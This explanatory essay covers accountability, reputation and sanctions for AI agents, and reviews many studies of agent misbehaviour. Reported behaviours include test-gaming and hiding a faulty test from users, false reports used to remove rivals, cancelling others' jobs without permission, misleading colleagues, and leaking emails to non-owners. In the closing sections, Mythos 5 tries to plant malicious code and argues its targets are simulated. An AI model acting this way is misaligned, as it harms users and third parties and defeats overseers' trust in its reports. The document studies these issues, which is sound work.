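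They contrast this law-following AI with an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law for its user whenever the benefit outweighs the risk. A henchman may still behave well if a lawsuit or a scandal would hurt its user, because it weighs the gain against pF and qR in the background section's inequality, as a calculating firm does. A law-following agent would reject the illegal option without making the comparison.

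The law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. The instruction is empty because no law applies to either. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but O'Keefe expects that to get harder as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves. O'Keefe therefore proposes making agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. The law could also require the AI model's developer and deployer to make sure that the agent complies.

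All this would make agents obey existing law but would not add to what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many immoral actions are legal, "often rightfully so", and say they do not want law to be the only constraint on agents. They prefer law to a developer's own values because legislatures make law openly and courts can settle disputes about it. Their example of relying on a developer's values is Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and convinced many people that the company was imposing its politics.

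The law already builds obedience into corporations, for example by granting charters only for lawful purposes and penalising directors who knowingly break the law. Rio Tinto was subject to rules of this kind when it lawfully destroyed the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge. AI agents that follow the law could also cause lawful harm.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that an agent that only carries out its user's wishes would not fear for its reputation, whereas a human employee might. Some workshop participants replied that market pressure would still restrain the companies that deploy agents. This pressure only works if the public knows which company to blame.

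### Five thousand shops and one sales tactic

Suppose a software company builds a sales agent on a famous developer's model and rents it to 5,000 small online shops. Each shop tells its agent to sell more extended warranties. The agents learn that customers who have just mentioned an illness or a death in the family are more likely to say yes, so they make the offer then. Everything they say is true, and no law forbids the timing. If each shop sells 20 unnecessary warranties a month at $40 each, it takes in $800 a month, and customers across all the shops lose $48 million a year.

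The agents have no customers or savings to lose, though the next section considers whether names and ratings could give them something like a reputation. The shops are the users, and customers see only the shops' names. But few people campaign over $40, and a customer can't know that thousands of others had the same experience. The shop's owner asked only for more sales and may not know either. A manager's reluctance to do harm (M in the inequality) can't restrain a tactic the manager doesn't know about.

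The software company, as the deployer, could find the pattern in its records, but its customers are the shops, and they are pleased with the results. The developer is furthest from the sale and can say that it neither set the target nor wrote the agent's instructions, but it is the only company in the chain that most newspaper readers would recognise.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that people who deal with an AI agent may not know whom it acts for. The law of agency encourages human agents to disclose this, partly so that others can decide whether to do business with the person the agent represents. Human agents, unlike software, can also face financial and criminal penalties.

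Early disputes suggest that people blame the company that offers them the AI product. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database, and Replit's chief executive apologised, although the underlying model came from another company. Some participants in a workshop on law-following AI worried that treating agents as legal actors would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an agent's duties would not remove those of the people who build and direct it.

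### Hidden agents and famous developers

Public pressure could be weaker on AI agents than on ordinary companies because agents do much of their work for businesses, out of public view. A client who checks only the finished work may also miss how the agent did it. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports on a test of 12 models doing simulated office tasks. The agents met the requirements for a correct result in 26,151 runs but broke a safety rule in 2,589 of those, about 10 per cent.

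An agent's owner can also remain anonymous. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh's character. Its operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything it was doing. The incident attracted a lot of attention, but people didn't know whom to hold responsible.

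Freely downloadable models create a similar problem. Anyone with suitable computers can modify one and run it privately. The developer can't see what people do with the model or take it back, and has no subscription income for a boycott to reduce.

On the other hand, a few developers supply the models behind a huge number of agents, which makes those developers easier to expose. Suppose each of the 5,000 shops has a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone documents its warranty tactic. A single shop has little to fear. But if the chances are independent, the probability that somebody catches at least one shop is

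1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

A reporter investigating a complaint about an AI agent could test the same model elsewhere and find the same behaviour everywhere, and the agents' records could confirm it. That would turn thousands of minor complaints into one national story. But the reporter would need access to the records, and the companies that hold them may refuse.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. Flattery is legal, but so many people used the same model that they could compare examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That August it removed GPT-4o, and users who missed the model's warmth persuaded the company to restore it for paying customers. Users can therefore pressure a company into changing a model quickly, but they do not always want the less harmful one.

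Public comparisons could help buyers tell developers apart. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports on 78 models and names their developers. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It adds that downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and that most public safety data still comes from developers' own tests.

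The two Google models differ almost eightfold, so a developer's general reputation is a poor guide to any one of its models. Cheating mainly hurts the customer who wanted the work done, so buyers have a selfish reason to care, as a dishonest bank's clients do. The warranty agents might do very well on this benchmark because they do what the shops asked. Gray Swan also tests for "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, which is closer to the warranty example. The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether it changes what companies buy.

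### Campaigns against AI companies

Consumers have tried to punish an AI company for a contract that was apparently lawful. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department that night, and campaigners urged people to delete ChatGPT. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated, in figures published by TechCrunch, that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295 per cent higher on 28 February than the day before, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51 per cent.

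Uninstalls had almost quadrupled, but perhaps from a very low level. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes the app each day, the campaign raised that to about one in 500. Some of those people may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser or come back later. Switching was easy because Claude does much the same job, just as Bud Light drinkers could switch to Coors. OpenAI amended the agreement within days to rule out the deliberate surveillance of Americans, but it kept the contract. Its employees were also among the critics, so the lost users may not be why it made the change.

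The public can also blame an AI company for what its users request. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Critics blamed X and its owner, Elon Musk, as well as the users. X restricted the feature in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. Many of the images were illegal, so the case is weak evidence of what public anger can do about lawful harm.

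### Safety promises and Anthropic's first day of trading

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Like ESG ratings, these scores measure disclosure better than conduct, because a company could protect its weights well and say nothing about it.

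Breaking a promise can bring criticism but few other visible consequences. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they test their models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

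In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision and that signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day and closed 17 per cent above their offer price, according to the Associated Press.

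The sequence is weak evidence that investors did not care. An event study is impossible because a share that has never traded has no expected price path. Banks also tend to set the offer price below what they think investors will pay. American share offerings since 1980 have gained an average of just under 20 per cent on their first day, according to data collected by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Anthropic's shares might have risen further without the statement. Investors had also known about the dropped promise for nine months, so the offer price may already have reflected it.

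Even a clean measurement of the share price movement would show only what investors expected the company to earn, not whether they agreed with the statement. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December, so the first day was a poor guide even to the next two weeks. Customers leaving or researchers turning down jobs would be better evidence of a reputational sanction.

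### Ethical shopping by AI agents

AI agents also buy things for people, which could make boycotts easier or harder. An agent could reduce C, the switching cost in the boycott section's inequality, by checking the records of hundreds of manufacturers in seconds. It also wouldn't return to the old brand out of habit. But W, the shopper's wish not to give a company money or be seen with its products, affects the purchase only if the agent knows about it. Riedl and Desai suggest that an agent sent to buy groceries could reasonably assume it should find the best price. An agent that assumed this would ignore any ethical preference its user had not mentioned.

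Experiments so far provide little direct evidence on this. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels. All the AI models favoured products in the top row. They avoided items marked as sponsored and preferred those the platform endorsed, and price affected some models' choices much more than others'. The researchers did not vary how the manufacturers behaved. Still, their results suggest that changing the model can change what people buy even when their preferences stay the same. In a direct test, researchers would tell agents that their users were boycotting a brand, then make that brand slightly cheaper than its rivals.

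An agent may also serve interests that conflict with its user's. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The same kind of deal could lead an agent to recommend a brand that its user wants to avoid, and the user might never find out why.

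Default settings could matter more than any campaign. If 20 million people used the same shopping agent and 1 per cent turned on an option to avoid companies with poor labour records, 200,000 people would be taking part. If the option were on by default and 90 per cent left it on, 18 million would be. The developer would then be deciding which lawful conduct to punish, and could expect the same complaints about imposed values that Google received over its pictures of soldiers.

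## Reputation and sanctions among AI agents

An AI agent that works under a lasting name can build its own reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) gives the example of ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives each agent a public identity and lets clients attach ratings to it. A good record should bring an agent more work, so the agent has something to lose, as trusted firms do in Klein and Leffler's model.

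Ratings can discipline an agent only if its identity lasts. The owner of a badly rated agent can escape its record by abandoning the account and opening a new one. Plumbing firms change their names for the same reason, but software can create new accounts automatically and at very little cost.

The threat of a bad rating can make an AI agent behave better only if whoever chooses its actions responds to lost earnings. That may be the owner, who receives the money and can change the agent's instructions, or the agent itself, if it considers future earnings when choosing what to do. If neither responds, clients can still stop hiring the agent.

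### When cheating pays

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that decides each period whether to serve its clients honestly or steal from them and damage its reputation. Clients entrust it with an amount of business, v, which grows as its ratings improve and its record gets longer. The agent can steal a share, θ, of that business or earn a fee, f, on each unit by acting honestly. Some markets require a deposit of s per unit of business, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Holding the deposit costs an honest agent a fraction, a, of its value, because the money could be earning a return elsewhere. Resetting its identity costs the agent k.

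Ignoring the cost of good service and all future income, cheating pays at once when

[θ − f − s(1 − a)]v − k > 0

Suppose an agent can steal half of the business it handles (θ = 0.5), earns a 5 per cent fee (f = 0.05), pays 0.2 for a reset and has no deposit. When the agent is new and v = 0.1, the left side is 0.45 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.155, so cheating loses money. Once the agent is established and clients trust it with more business (v = 1), the left side rises to 0.25 and cheating becomes profitable.

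A deposit of 40 per cent, with a holding cost of 4 per cent, changes the established agent's result to −0.134. With these numbers, any deposit above about 26 per cent would remove the immediate gain.

An agent that cheats also loses future income, which can be worth much more than what it stole. The size of this loss depends on how highly the agent values later earnings and how quickly it can win back the lost business under a new identity. The table continues the example without a deposit and assumes that the agent cheats only once.

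| Value today of 1 unit of income next period | Business under the new identity | Total from staying honest | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Stays at 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.395 |
| 0.80 | Stays at 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | Back to 1 next period | 1.00 | 1.25 |

In the top row, the honest agent earns 0.05 every period, for a total value of 1.00. The cheat gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 immediately, but its new identity earns so little that its total is only 0.395. Cheating becomes worth more than honesty if the agent cares much less about the future, or if clients trust the new identity as fully as the old one. Gatta and colleagues note that future income counts for more when clients arrive frequently, so a busy agent has more reason to stay honest.

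They also found that a better reputation can either increase or reduce the overall temptation to cheat. When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if θ × (1 − the value in the table's first column) is greater than f, which in the example means a value below 0.9. An agent in this situation has a reason to behave well while it is small and steal once clients trust it.

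A market can discourage cheating by forcing offenders to start again with a new account, because a damaged account with a long history still attracts some clients. In the researchers' calculations, a forced restart generally reduced the number of situations in which cheating was profitable. It works as a punishment only if new accounts attract little business, since otherwise the offender can leave its bad record behind and keep trading.

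Even when nobody cheats, deposits make each extra client less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to spend money on improving its service. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. They have not tested their model on data from real agent markets, and they assume that an agent calculates its long-term profit correctly.

### When agents can report each other

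Another approach is to ask agents in a market to report each other's misconduct. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations: agents advertising products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake whose fish stock could collapse. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing, so some rules went beyond what the law requires.

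Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Some had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with hints about abusing the reporting system. Others ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report another, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

When every report led to removal, the specially trained agents used false reports to get rid of competitors. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because another company's overfishing reduced their own catch.

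Ye and Steinhardt then compared five systems. They measured the share of rule-breakers each one removed (the true positive rate) and the share of rule-abiding agents it removed by mistake (the false positive rate). They combined the two rates into a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. They tested each system on 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent.

| System | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
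|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small AI model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but removes the reporter if the report fails the check | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Gives less weight to reporters with a poor record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more | 1.77 | 4.47 |

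Backfire did best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. EscRepVote was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. When both caught rule-breakers at the same rate, the researchers' best system removed half as many rule-abiding agents as the naive one.

EscRepVote gives each further false report more weight, so an agent can't make up for regular lies with a few accurate reports. Each reporter starts with a reliability of 2/3. If the first false report counts three times as much as an accurate one and the second counts six times as much, reliability falls to 2/6 and then to 2/12. Under RepVote, the same two reports would leave it at 2/5.

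These results show that a market can identify and exclude bad agents, but they don't show that the threat of exclusion improves agents' behaviour. The simulations also didn't let agents reset their identities. If a removed agent could return under a new identity with its reliability reset to 2/3, even the best system would have to identify and exclude it again each time.

### An offender that sanctions did not deter

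Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, looked at whether punishment changes an agent's conduct. They ran a simulated town of ten agents that could commit crimes such as theft and assault, and penalised an agent when the system upheld a report against it. One agent received 54 of the 57 penalties and carried on as before. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn.

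The result may not apply to many other agents. All ten used the same Grok model, and the main offender's instructions told it to create conflict, so it treated being reported as more of the conflict it was meant to create. The researchers were also testing a record-keeping system they had designed, though they registered their plans in advance and published the data. They roughly estimated that intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, while the expected penalty was at most about 69 because victims and witnesses reported only a third of crimes, so an agent that understood the penalties perfectly might also have reoffended.

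Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they thought the punishment would be harsher. In another, contracts and mediation produced far more cooperation than reputation did. Agents can evidently respond to penalties, but an operator may be able to make an agent ignore them just by instructing it to.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

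One agent's good record is also a poor guide to how a team of such agents will behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to meet the first target at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

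A team of one manager and eight programmers made more dangerous choices than a single agent using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so clients can't assume that a more capable model will make a team safer or more dangerous.

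Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffused responsibility. Each programmer focused on its own part, and the teams were less likely to test whether the whole program was safe. Agents that did notice a problem often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification from the manager combined with a safety lead that could change any part of the program.

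This makes it hard for a client to target a sanction. A bad rating for the whole team would not identify the cause, and a programmer that had done its part correctly would have no obvious fault to correct.

Agents that work for different people can also do harm without anyone intending it. In one experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30 per cent if the agents could message each other and 7 per cent if they couldn't.

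Some agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission. Agents using GPT and Qwen models did this an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those using Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, so scoring by the group's success would have rewarded it.

Neither study used ratings or penalties to solve these problems. Paliskara and colleagues improved the results by adding a team leader and, in a simulated clinic, by giving the agents better instructions. The clinic's agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients who lost their slots. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. But these remedies need someone with authority over all the agents,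 which a market of competing owners may not have.

### Harm to people who give no ratings

ERC-8004 collects its ratings from clients, and in Gatta and colleagues' model an honest agent's reputation depends on the quality of its service to clients. An agent that harms somebody else therefore keeps its reputation as long as its clients are satisfied. For example, a researcher might well give top marks to an agent that finished a job for them by cancelling a colleague's job.

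Client ratings can even reward lawful harm. Suppose two agents plan delivery routes. One saves its client $200 a day by sending lorries down a residential street at night, which no local rule forbids. The other avoids the street so that 300 residents can sleep. The clients see only the cost, so the first agent gets better ratings and more work. The British firms that harmed third parties also suffered no measurable loss of market value, but the public at least knew who they were.

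A market could also let residents file reports. The fishing simulation gives some reason for optimism, since even badly trained agents reported accurately when they shared the damage. But residents would have to find out which agent had planned the route, and the market would need a rule against night deliveries and a way to screen out false complaints from the agent's rivals. A company that runs the market and earns a fee on every job has little reason to do this.

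### Proposals to tie agents to accountable owners

Several proposals would make it harder for owners to abandon an agent's record. In the earlier example, if a reset cost the owner more than 0.45 instead of 0.2, even the most trusted agent would gain nothing immediately by cheating. Linking every account to a verified owner could raise the cost that much, because clients could see the owner's past agents.

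Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, compare this with registering a company, a car or a ship. Registration does not prevent all harm, but it identifies someone who is answerable for it. They describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with three levels:

- **Basic registration** gives the agent a unique identifier.
- **Standard registration** also records its purpose, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how independently it can act. In return, the deployer gets some legal protection.
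- **Full registration** adds a bond, which works much like the deposit in Gatta and colleagues' model, and a procedure for settling disputes.

Blycha and colleagues propose a stricter system that would link each agent to an identified person or company and to a record of what that owner has authorised. Other participants' systems would check the record before each important action and refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The protection would grow as more organisations joined, but unregistered agents could still trade with organisations that had not joined.

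Existing law covers much less. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to enter certain high-risk systems in a public database, but Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside those categories. They also found no digital identity scheme in force that covered AI agents. Estonia is testing identity codes for them, and a draft law in Vietnam would let people trace software to its owner or manager. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on identifying AI agents.

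Some agents may have no owner to register. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software. The agent would need a stable identity that people can contact and penalise, which they call an address. An official register or a cryptographic code could provide one.

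The comparison with ships is limited because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while an agent may have very little money and copies on servers in several countries. Seizing one copy would achieve little if another could carry on the business.

Registration would also help courts more than campaigners. A victim of lawful harm usually has no legal claim, so the owner's name is useful mainly for putting pressure on the owner through customers, investors or the press. Blycha and colleagues would keep the register "name-blind" and let only the parties involved see the full record of what an agent did. That protects privacy and business secrets, but the residents kept awake by the lorries would not count as parties and so could not see the full record.

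## Whether trained values can replace outside pressure

A human dispatcher told to send lorries down a residential street at night might have refused, or at least complained to a manager. When an AI agent plans the route, the company may have no employee who has to think about the residents' sleep. Employees who refuse lawful work seldom stop it for good, but they can delay it, as the Rolls-Royce workers in East Kilbride did, and their objections warn managers that the public may object too. If agents take over the work, that restraint disappears unless developers can train something like it into the models.

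### Experiments on delegated cheating

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when a machine will carry it out, and whether the machine refuses as often as a person would. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. The true total was 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60 cents.

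When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others left the reporting to a simple program. Of these, about 75 per cent were honest if they had to write a rule for each number, about 50 per cent if they chose example data for the program to copy, and about 15 per cent if they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let people collect the extra money without spelling out a lie. Similarly, the shop owners in the warranty example ask for more sales and never have to decide whether to approach the bereaved.

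In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI models. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from the models than from people. Another 975 participants then acted as the human agents, with a bonus for following instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people complied with 42 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, and OpenAI's GPT-4 with 93 per cent. In a second game, where under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent.

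On these figures, replacing people with GPT-4 would more than double full cheating, even if nobody asked for it more often. The difference grows when a plan needs several people's help. If five people must all cooperate and each has a 42 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 1.3 per cent. If each has a 93 per cent chance, it is about 70 per cent. This calculation probably exaggerates how well human refusal works in a real company, because the five decisions may not be independent and the boss may be able to replace anyone who refuses. An employee with rent to pay may also obey more readily than a volunteer who stands to lose a few cents.

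Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. After a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, three of the four models they tested still cheated most of the time. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Such bans are not much help against lawful harm, because someone has to foresee the particular harm, and a user who wants the profit has no reason to add a ban.

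### Law, its purpose and ethical judgment

Supporters of law-following AI want law to be the main constraint on AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues for this on grounds of legitimacy. In a democracy, people can comment on a proposed rule, contact the legislators who will vote on it and serve on the juries that apply it. The rules that AI models learn mostly come from private companies, with little public input. Law is also far more detailed, because courts have had to apply it to real disputes, while an instruction such as "uphold fairness" comes with only a few examples.

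Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", not a complete solution. An agent that followed only the letter of the law could still time its warranty offers to catch people in distress. For unclear cases, they suggest that agents could also borrow judges' methods, some of which interpret a rule in light of its purpose or wider principles such as justice. In *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), legal alignment includes both obeying existing rules and respecting the values that keep legal institutions legitimate.

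Reading a law for its purpose would rule out some lawful harm, mainly where a company has found a loophole. This works less well when the legislature deliberately allowed the harm. Western Australia's 1972 heritage act was meant to preserve Aboriginal sites, but it let a minister approve their destruction. An agent planning the blast at Juukan Gorge could have used the act's purpose to argue for or against it.

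OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, go beyond law to cover social norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The version revised on 29 October 2026 rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attention to the people affected and respect for social and professional norms.

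OpenAI treats human intent as the foundation for how its models behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it explained that it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, partly because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone.

Anthropic relies more on the model's own ethical judgment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that human conscience and professional culture act as a backstop when the law permits something morally catastrophic, and it asks Claude to provide the same backstop. Claude may decline to take part in work it judges seriously wrong. For now, though, it may not report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough. A Claude agent could therefore refuse a task, as the East Kilbride workers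 did, but it should not leak documents to a newspaper.

Under either company's rules, an agent planning the night deliveries should consider the residents. The rules are more likely to differ when a user knowingly wants something lawful but very harmful that no fixed boundary covers. OpenAI starts from the user's goal, while Anthropic leaves more room to refuse on moral grounds. Written rules also help least in hard cases like this. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the answer is difficult. He also found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

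### Who chooses the values

A company that trains ethical judgment into its models has to decide whose ethics to use. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, objects that the values in Anthropic's constitution are those of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies, with the independent individual at their centre. A developer's moral views could govern millions of agents, whereas a dispatcher with eccentric views affects one company's lorries. Some of those agents may work in countries where people think differently about family, religion or authority.

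The usual reply is that developers are already choosing values. A model trained only to satisfy its user reflects a decision that the user's wishes count for more than the interests of others, such as neighbours trying to sleep. Relying on law doesn't remove the choice. Kolt and colleagues point out that somebody must decide which country's law an agent should follow, and the options include the law where its servers are, where its developer is based and where the people it affects live.

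A neutral model is impossible, but it doesn't follow that companies should choose a model's values alone. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Publication lets outsiders criticise a developer's values but gives them no vote on those values, and few developers have let the public help write them.

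### What newer models do

The models in the Köbis experiments are now old, and later studies have used different tasks. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks with a faulty test, which agents could pass only by cheating, usually by adding code for that one case. Cheating here breaks no law but leaves the customer with bad software. The agents cheated in 64.4 per cent of 2,640 attempts. Threatening to shut the agent down made little difference, as the rate was 61.4 per cent under that threat and 64.7 per cent under no pressure.

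| Model | Released | Cheated | Told the user about the faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 70% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0% | 96.7% |

Claude's cheating almost vanished between one month's release and the next. Greater capability probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, CyberScoop reported in July. The researchers suspected training methods instead. If they are right, developers can train some kinds of restraint quickly.

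Other agents can also influence a model that lacks firm restraint of its own. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested agents with a teammate that stayed silent, set an honest example or set a dishonest one. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78 per cent of cases with the silent teammate, 45 per cent with the honest one and 98 per cent with the dishonest one. Two Claude models never cheated, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always did and never opened the teammate's message. Across all seven models the teammate's example made only a modest difference, so an honest team can't be relied on to correct a badly trained agent.

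Restraint in one kind of work may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5 cheated in only one of its 60 coding attempts. But in *Trilemma* (2026), where agents in a simulated office had a reason to want a particular task, 11 of 20 agents using the same model misled a colleague without saying anything specifically false. Four agents, possibly including some of those 11, made false claims. One tactic was to admit that a colleague was badly unprepared for a job and present this as a chance to learn. Agents often noticed that they were being deceptive and then argued the concern away. Misleading a colleague without stating a falsehood is closer to lawful harm than cheating on a test is, since no one could point to a lie.

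Agents can also fail to refuse because the harm isn't obvious. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including one that led an agent to disclose 124 email records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. Requests that lead to lawful harm seldom look suspicious. For example, an agent asked only to find the cheapest delivery route would have to work out for itself that 300 people live along the road.

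### When a model's answers and actions differ

Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to predict its behavior. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models 200 written dilemmas each, then impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose to cheat in the dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding attempts. Two Claude models never cheated. Across the models and levels of pressure, stated willingness to cheat was only weakly related to actual cheating, although five models are too few for a precise estimate.

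AISI found a similar gap in a more serious case. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repeats, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. Other developers' models showed similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

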